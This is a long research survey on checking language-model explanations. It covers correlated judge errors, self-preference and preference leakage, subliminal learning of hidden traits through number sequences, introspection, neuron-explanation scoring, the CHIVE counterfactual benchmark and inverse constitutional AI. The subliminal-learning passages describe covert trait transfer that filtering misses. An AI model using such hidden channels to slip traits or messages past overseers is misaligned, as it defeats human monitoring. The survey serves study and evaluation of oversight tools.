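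The formula shows how this can happen. If two checkers each accept 20% of false statements, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving $\rho$ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family. False agreement varied from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so the developer alone is a poor basis for choosing a checker. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges text that another has written, as happens in a round trip, than when both judge fixed statements.

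They also measured some of the shared error without knowing which claims are true. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Only one can be right, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors.

But counting contradictions would miss the misconception about `round`. Both models would accept "rounds halves up" and reject "rounds halves to the even number", and those answers don't contradict each other. Models that answer consistently produce few contradictions, so the method reveals least about the checkers people would most want to use.

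### Judges that favor their relatives

Because judges tend to favor their own text, many leaderboards exclude the judge from the ranking. This assumes that the judge is fair to every other model.

Goel and colleagues tested this assumption with nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked the models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge tended to mark right (average correlation 0.84). The correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers right for its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

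This may have little to do with taste, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark a wrong answer as right whatever its style. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues call their result a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing how good the model is.

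*Preference Leakage* (2025) comes closer to measuring taste. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to open-ended questions. If GPT-4o prefers the student trained on GPT-4o's answers and Gemini prefers the one trained on Gemini's, the difference between their preferences can't come from the students' quality, because both judges saw the same texts.

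The leakage score measures this. Write $w_{ii}$ for the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher, and $\bar w_i$ for the average of that and the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. For students $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii} - \bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right]$$

If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%. For one pair of students, Li, Sun and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data:

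| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| writer had trained on the judge's output | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) | 8.9% |
| same developer, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias fades quickly as models become less closely related, but models from different developers can still share preferences. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 scored near zero when compared with each other, but both scored high when compared with Gemini. Since the score only measures how far two judges' preferences diverge, the near-zero result could mean that neither judge was biased, or that both favored the same style and would therefore confirm each other's judgments. The same circularity can arise when one model both writes the queries for a search test and decides which documents are relevant.

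Much of the effect seems to come from the text's style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. Asking the judges would not have revealed this, because they recognized their own students' answers at or below chance, although a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time.

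### Numbers that pass on a love of owls

A hidden signal differs from a shared taste because the text may show no sign of what it passes on. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy also came to prefer owls. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*, and it occurred mostly when the two models had the same starting point. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for Qwen2.5-7B.

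Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how the instruction changes the first model's activations on average:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{“You love cats”}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

Removing this direction, $v$, from the activations while the model wrote its numbers stopped almost all of the preference from passing to the second copy. Adding $v$ without any instruction did pass the preference on. Adding $v$ makes a model more likely to name cats, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways that are unrelated to cats and depend on that model's weights. Another copy that learns to imitate the numbers develops a similar shift in its own activations, and so acquires the preference. In a different model, those numbers have no such link to cats. Adding the equivalent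 direction to an OLMo model made it worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen model.

Subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share their starting weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had concluded that it does. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small models whose training history they knew. They trained students on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal, then counted how many favored that animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher.

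| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. A student closely related to the teacher usually picks up far more of the preference, but one with a different architecture can still pick up some. When the student learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead of its numbers, identical models no longer had a consistent advantage. This may be partly because some of these signals are simple. In the smallest models, artificial sequences that preserved only how often the teacher started with each number, a pattern an outsider could find by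 counting, still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on how many parameters the fine-tuning method trained, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions. In one of their experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favorite animal 9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50% of the time when given the same standard instruction as in training, but only 13% of the time without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, so the fine-tuning method isn't the whole explanation, but their model had only 160 million weights.

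The main limitation in applying these experiments to round trips is that the effect happens during training. The students' weights changed over thousands of examples, whereas an off-the-shelf generator reads a description once and doesn't change. A natural language autoencoder is closer to the experiments, because its describer and generator start as copies of the same model and the generator trains on the describer's text throughout. The experiments show that reading the text, or filtering it for a topic, is a poor way to rule out hidden signals, though they don't show that such pairs exchange them.

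Paraphrasing is a better precaution, but a paraphraser from the same model family may add signals of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the training data consisted of faithful paraphrases in ordinary language, and two of five animal preferences still passed strongly from one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to another.

A judge can pass a trait to another model without writing any text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that training on a biased judge's choices between answers moved models towards the judge's favorite animal, though not consistently for every animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that when researchers select existing preference data to favor a trait, the effect carries over to different student models. In that case, using a different developer's model would not protect against the effect.

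### What a relative can read

There is also a good reason to choose a model from the same family. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behavior. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A language model might similarly be able to explain its own activations better than an outside model could, because it already computes with them.

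In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the descriptions for similarity to reference labels. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.

Those labels are imperfect, but another experiment had a better standard. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". An explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what it would change to. The researchers then removed the hint to check the prediction. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83% of the time, and a Llama model with the same training was right 58% of the time. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B got 9%, so the model needs training to use whatever access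 it has to itself. A misconception shared by two models can't inflate these scores, because the correct answers come from an experiment on the target and not from another model's reading of the explanation.

The explainer doesn't have to be the same model as the target to have this advantage. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, described the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The large Llama model improved from 64 to 74 after researchers trained a conversion step to align its activations with the target's. The advantage apparently comes from the explainer and target representing things in similar ways. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found that models usually decode their own activations better than other models do, most consistently when the task is to recover specific facts. A rough conversion between two models' activations preserves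 the general meaning better than it preserves names.

The describer that recovers details best may also be the most likely to share the target's mistakes. A developer who replaces it with one from another model family to gain independence could lose more of the kinds of detail that current descriptions already lack.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Chalnev noticed that a describer may work out an answer instead of reading it from the activation. For example, if the describer finds only "United States" in the activation and someone asks which currency the activation points to, it can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge.

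Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked this for two earlier methods for putting activations into words. They asked questions of this kind in six categories and compared the methods with a plain language model that saw the input text but no activations. With Llama, the better method and the plain model both answered 64% correctly. With Ministral, another open model, the plain model scored higher, 68% to 61%. The benchmark therefore couldn't show that the methods revealed anything about the target beyond its input. In a further experiment, they gave the describer knowledge that the target lacked, and it tended to answer from that knowledge.

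Anthropic raises the same problem about its Activation Oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations and usually start as copies of that model. An oracle could combine several clues about a user and report that the user is Irish, even if the target model never inferred this.

Guessing is harder to detect when the describer is a copy of the target. The copy has nearly all of the target's knowledge, so its guess usually matches the target's real state, and the guess will also fit what a generator from the same family has learned. To separate privileged access from shared knowledge, researchers have to create situations in which the two explanations predict different results.

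One way to test for privileged access is to give another model the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about how one of them behaves. A model with privileged access should have predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, but the two did equally well. This conflicts with the experiment on hints, possibly because the tasks differ, since much of a model's behavior in ordinary conversation may be easy to learn from examples alone.

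A comparison with siblings tests more narrowly whether the target's advantage comes from special knowledge of itself. If a sibling with similar activations does as well as the target, as Llama-3-8B did, the advantage comes from similarity instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that all such advantages come from similarity. Its own interpretation is that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that predicting its own outputs doesn't show awareness of how it produces them.

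Researchers can also ask about something that the model's text doesn't give away. Models can report their "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that these reports followed the style of the text. After writing a "factual" sentence, a model generally reported a low temperature whatever the setting was. An outsider who read the sentence could have made the same guess, so the reports don't necessarily show knowledge of an internal state.

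The most informative test gives the target knowledge that its relatives can't have. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly drawn preferences. The models' later reports correlated with the preferences they had learned, while reports from models without this fine-tuning did not. Because the preferences were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from shared knowledge. However, they may have either observed their own decisions or recalled a fact about themselves stored during fine-tuning, and the experiment doesn't show which.

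The same approach would work for a describer of activations. Suppose someone fine-tunes the target to treat 3,000 milligrams of paracetamol as the daily limit, but leaves the describer with the usual 4,000. They then give the target a question about the limit that mentions neither number. If the describer writes 3,000, it must have got the number from the activation. If it writes 4,000, it has reported its own knowledge, and an untuned generator from the same family would have no basis for flagging the error.

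## Explanation simulation: predicting a model's behaviour from a description of it

A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation, and its generator rebuilds that activation. In explanation simulation, the description covers a pattern of behaviour, and the generator uses it to predict what the model will do with other inputs. This is a harder test, because a false description can fail on each new input. But it fails only on inputs where a true description would lead to a different prediction, so the result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose.

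### Describing neurons

A *neuron* in a language model is one of the numbers among its activations, and it *fires* on a token when that number is high. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4, given only the explanation and a text, predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. With $a$ for the real activations and $\hat a$ for the predicted ones, the score is their correlation:

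$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, \hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

More than 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. OpenAI also warns in its summary that the explanations describe the text a neuron responds to but not the neuron's effect on the output. A neuron that fires on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. Even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, so it could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

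*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words each explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for words the neuron fired on. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of the words its explanation covered (the explanation's *precision*), and the explanation covered only 50% of the words the neuron fired on (its *recall*). The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

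The original score missed these errors because of how OpenAI chose the test texts. GPT-4 made predictions for ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a text contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all texts does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is

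$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

With one such text in 1,000, that is about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of its two years.

Among the 300 explanations, higher-scoring ones were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that such explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But a reader who sees the explanation "days of the week" will assume that the neuron fires on "Thursday".

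Huang and colleagues also tested how neurons affect the output. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". They took neurons whose explanations mention locations, gave them the values they have in a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model now named that country's capital. In most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones fire on the relevant words changed it far more often. So the model's answers did depend on some of its neurons, but the explanations were of little use for finding them.

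### Other ways to score a description

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five methods for sparse autoencoder features that need less. One of its examples is a feature for the "tight end", a position in American football.

| Method | What the scorer gets | What the score measures |
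|---|---|---|
| Simulation (the original) | the description and a text | how well it predicts the strength of firing on each token |
| Detection | the description and several texts | whether it picks the texts in which the feature fires |
| Fuzzing | the description and texts with some words marked | whether it picks the texts with the right words marked |
| Surprisal | the description, followed by a text | whether the description makes the text easier to predict |
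| Embedding | the description and a text, each turned into a list of numbers | whether the description is closer to texts in which the feature fires |
| Intervention | text the model wrote while researchers manipulated the feature | whether this text makes the description more likely |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A description that names the right words but omits their context can score well in fuzzing, where the words are already marked, and worse in detection. For 100,000 features, fuzzing with a Llama model would cost about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

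Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. But the raters judged how well a description fit individual texts. If the feature fired in all of those texts, as the rating scale suggests, a description would not be rated lower for covering too much.

Intervention scoring is the only one of these methods that tests a claim about the model's output. Write $z$ for the description, $i$ for a text the model writes under the intervention and $g$ for one it writes normally. The score is

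$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words to do with reputation, although there was no simple description of the texts in which it fired. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention can make the model write the same thing whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

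### Rare features and balanced tests

Suppose a description correctly predicts 90% of the tokens on which a feature fires (its *sensitivity*) and 90% of those on which it doesn't (its *specificity*). On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 90%.

Now suppose that the feature fires on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens of ordinary text it fires 1,000 times, and the description predicts 900 of these. It also wrongly predicts firing on 10% of the other 999,000 tokens, which makes 99,900 false alarms. Only 900 of its 100,800 predictions of firing are right, or 0.9%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a feature that fires on a share $r$ of tokens, the share of right predictions is

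$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)}$$

A balanced test score barely reflects this problem. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99.91% would make half of the predictions of firing correct, instead of fewer than one in a hundred, but would raise the score only from 90% to 95%. Plain accuracy on ordinary text is no better, because a description that never predicts firing would be right 99.9% of the time.

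The example is mild, because a typical feature fires less often. Paulo and colleagues report that it fires in fewer than 0.01% of texts, and at that rate fewer than one in 1,000 predictions that the feature fires would be right. This may not matter to someone who only wants to compare two descriptions, but an overseer who uses a description to decide which texts should raise an alarm would get almost nothing but false alarms.

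Texts picked at random are also easy to rule out. The description "American football" would distinguish a text about a tight end from one about *The Lord of the Rings* just as well as the description "tight end" would. The test can show that the broader description is wrong only if it includes texts about other football positions, just as Denamganaï's lineups needed close rivals. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of texts without the feature needs more work.

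Researchers still use balanced tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron and then uses the description to sort 20 texts, ten in which the neuron fires and ten in which it doesn't. Neurons in the new design scored 86.6%, against 56.5% for an ordinary dense model. Given this large gap, the new neurons are probably easier to describe, but 86.6% is not the chance that a prediction of firing is right. Because the same model wrote and used each description, any misconception it has can affect both steps. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the SAEBench benchmark also uses one model for both.

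How much the choice of test texts matters depends on whether the scores are used on their own or to rank different kinds of features. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used only random texts, instead of mixing them with the texts that activated each feature most strongly, scores fell significantly, but the learned features still beat the alternatives they were compared with.

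*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks. A sound metric should give a lower score when a description's predictions lose correct labels, and also when they gain wrong ones. Many common metrics fail, including recall alone, the difference in average activation, the area under the ROC curve (AUC, explained below), and any score based on a mixture of strongest-activating and random texts.

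A metric can miss added labels when a feature is rare. Widening a perfect description of the rare feature to cover twice as many tokens makes half of its positive predictions wrong, but lowers its specificity only from 100% to 99.9% and its balanced score only to 99.95%. Recall doesn't drop, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most evaluations measure only recall, because they check a description only against the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly.

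### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had a Llama model describe the features, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the random and trained networks overlapped, but the trained network scored higher in the smallest models.

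The scoring method can still give low scores. In a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same input twice, and the scores fell to near chance.

A random network processes the same word in a similar way each time, so one of its features can respond to a single word. "Fires on the word *because*" could be a true description of such a feature. The high scores therefore show that a description can predict a feature well even when the feature reflects nothing the network has learned, not that the descriptions are false.

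Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words a feature responds to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers.

Intervention scores might also separate trained networks from random ones, since they depend on how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores for a trained sparse autoencoder than for a random one. But both autoencoders were applied to a trained language model, so we can't infer from this result how well the method would work on Heap and colleagues' networks.

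### Explaining a decision

Suppose a model advises a nurse against another dose of paracetamol and explains, "I said no because the patient has reached the daily limit." Anyone guessing the model's advice from this explanation will guess right, because the explanation contains the answer. They would also guess right if it gave the patient's age as the reason instead.

The first reason implies that the advice would change if the patient had taken only 1,000 milligrams, while the second implies that it would stay the same. In 2023 Chen and colleagues proposed testing explanations this way, by whether they help an observer predict the model's output on altered versions of the input. They called this property *counterfactual simulatability*.

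Altering the input doesn't remove the leak completely. If 80% of the alterations leave the answer unchanged, an observer who always repeats the original answer will be right 80% of the time. A fair test therefore needs enough cases where the answer changes, and a comparison with an observer who gets no explanation.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues built such a test. Their pipeline, CHIVE, samples a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior in the responses and investigates it by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses after each edit.

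In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It usually claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced the error from 26 responses in 30 to one. Gemma had apparently treated `max` as the upper limit because of its name.

A model's own account of its behavior can fail this test. Researchers asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. Popularity shouldn't depend on the order of the list, but when the researchers moved the show from first place to last, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

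### Do interpretability tools improve the predictions?

Each test item in CHIVE is a claim that a specific edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The final test has roughly equal numbers of true and false claims (682 and 612 for Gemma-3-27B). The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from hypotheses that Opus had marked as worth testing. A separate model that wasn't given the results described each edit, so the wording couldn't reveal the outcome.

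A predictor model reads the conversation and the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also use a tool that reads the target model's activations. The predictor can't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would be running the experiment. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUC is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

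| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The predictors did use what they read. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on more than a tenth of the claims, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

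The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never said that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit statement of this for only three of 479 true claims. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame and that changing the default wouldn't matter. The predictor had answered correctly when it read only the conversation.

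The same kinds of tools have helped in experiments where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. In those experiments, the planted idea often shows up in the activations without appearing in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is always in the prompt, where the predictor can see it. The CHIVE result is therefore strong evidence that these tools add little to a careful reading of the conversation when the conversation contains the cause. It is weaker evidence about causes that the text doesn't contain, such as an unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test, and people most want the tools for these cases.

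Defenders could reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders and described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

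The value of an explanation also depends on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behavior, and gave the explanations to five other models along with the conversations. The weaker readers predicted the effects of edits better with the explanations than from the conversations alone, while the stronger ones did worse. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and a strong reader had more to lose than a weak one by trusting them. A developer who tested only with a weak reader would have concluded that the training worked.

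### Several properties called "faithful"

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model behaves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight ways to measure faithfulness. The explanations it covers rate the importance of each part of an input or pick out the most important parts.

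In their worked example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Explanation A rates the importance of the features as 12, 3, 2 and 1, B rates them as 2, 4, 3 and 1, and C as 2, 1, 4 and 3. Three of the criteria give these results:

| Explanation | Error in predicting the effect of removing one feature (lower is better) | Drop in score when only its top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop in score without its top two features (higher is better) |
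|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins one of the tests. A is exactly right about what happens when any single feature is removed, but the two features it ranks highest are almost useless by themselves, because the features work in combination. The measurements are all correct, but they test different claims, and a list of importance ratings doesn't specify which of these claims it makes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until somebody decides what the explanation is for.

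In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan has to state the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method, proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, divides the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 points each. A notice with room for two reasons then lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

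Descriptions in ordinary English can be even vaguer. Huang and colleagues cite a neuron explained as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron doesn't activate on a question mark, that contradicts the explanation only if it covers all sentence-ending punctuation rather than just periods. More than 30% of the explanations from OpenAI's project contain the phrase "related to", and an explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include spaghetti.

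## Checking whether a model follows a written constitution

A *constitution*, or model specification, is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Like the explanations of neurons, it is written in ordinary English, so people and models can interpret it differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between clear rules and good judgment as ways to guide a model. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contains strict prohibitions and advice such as "be rationally optimistic".

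Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had absorbed Anthropic's constitution, which is over 35,000 tokens long, in training, and that Richard Weiss got the model to recite it before Anthropic published it. This doesn't show that the model follows the constitution, because a model may still break a rule it can recite.

Researchers have run the round trip from both ends, starting either from people's choices or from the written principles.

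### From choices to principles and back

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from pairs of texts in which somebody has marked the better one. They look for the list $c$, of at most $n$ principles, that gives

$$\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a model $M$ makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. Their algorithm has five steps:

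1. A language model looks at each pair, sees which text won, and proposes rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to the pairs and says which text the rule favors, or that the rule is irrelevant.
5. The algorithm drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the best few, usually five.

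Findeis and colleagues first tried this on 30 pairs with planted preferences: cats over dogs, one T-shirt color over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 37.8% of the choices without a list of principles and 86.7% with one. The paper gives the planted color preference as green over blue, but the best list favored blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 choices. A list with the wrong color should have failed on the ten T-shirt pairs, so the paper probably states the preference backwards. The check can expose a false principle when the principle changes enough choices.

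Real preferences are harder to test because models already share many of them. On AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between model answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 72.6% of the time without a list and 68.5% with one. The list made the predictions slightly worse, so the 68.5% agreement is not evidence for it.

The researchers therefore reversed all the choices, so that the worse answer won. GPT-4o's agreement then rose from 26.9% without a list to 66.4% with one. A list that conveyed only "pick the worse answer" could account for the whole gain, because asking GPT-4o for the better answer and flipping its reply gave 72.3%. So the gain doesn't show that the lists captured the reversed preferences in any detail. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles, such as "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse its choices even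 where no principle applies. In that case, the score is hardly evidence for the other principles on the list.

They also gave one of GPT-4o's lists, the best on the training data, to two models from Anthropic:

| Model making the choices | Agreement without a list | Agreement with GPT-4o's list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

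Much of the gain carried over to another model family, so GPT-4o's authorship isn't the only reason the list works. GPT-3.5-Turbo shares a developer with GPT-4o but improved only from 35.9% to 39.5% with GPT-4o's lists, perhaps because it is worse at following rules that go against its training. The transfer between families doesn't confirm the individual principles, because a message as simple as "pick the worse answer" would also transfer easily.

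Testing one group's list on another group's choices gives a more informative baseline. Findeis and colleagues wrote lists for two groups of annotators from different parts of the world. Group A's list reproduced 77.2% of group A's choices, compared with 58.3% for no list and 50.0% for group B's list. Group B's list reproduced 61.5% of group B's choices, compared with 57.1% for no list. Both lists had an advantage because they were tested on the same choices that had been used to write them.

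### Two lists for the same choices

Even a perfect score leaves open which principles people used. Suppose that nurses compare answers to three questions about paracetamol:

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 words, gives the daily limit | 25 words, no limit |
| 2 | 80 words, gives the daily limit | 40 words, no limit |
| 3 | 45 words, gives the daily limit | 30 words, no limit |

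The principles "choose the answer that gives the daily limit" and "choose the longer answer" both reproduce all three choices. They disagree only when the shorter answer gives the limit and the longer one doesn't, for example when a 20-word answer includes it and a 90-word answer leaves it out. If 5% of pairs are like this, a test on 65 pairs contains about three of them, and the two principles' scores differ by about five percentage points. That is less than the nine-point difference between GPT-4o's best and worst scores across six runs of the AlpacaEval experiment with the original choices.

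The best list of principles for the original AlpacaEval choices began with one favoring redundant information. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously wanted redundancy, and they warn that several lists may fit the same data equally well. They still think such a principle is useful to know, because a model trained on the choices could learn to pad its answers whatever the annotators had in mind. That is a good reason to use the method to look for problems in data, but it doesn't support treating a list as an account of how people decided.

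### From principles to answers and back

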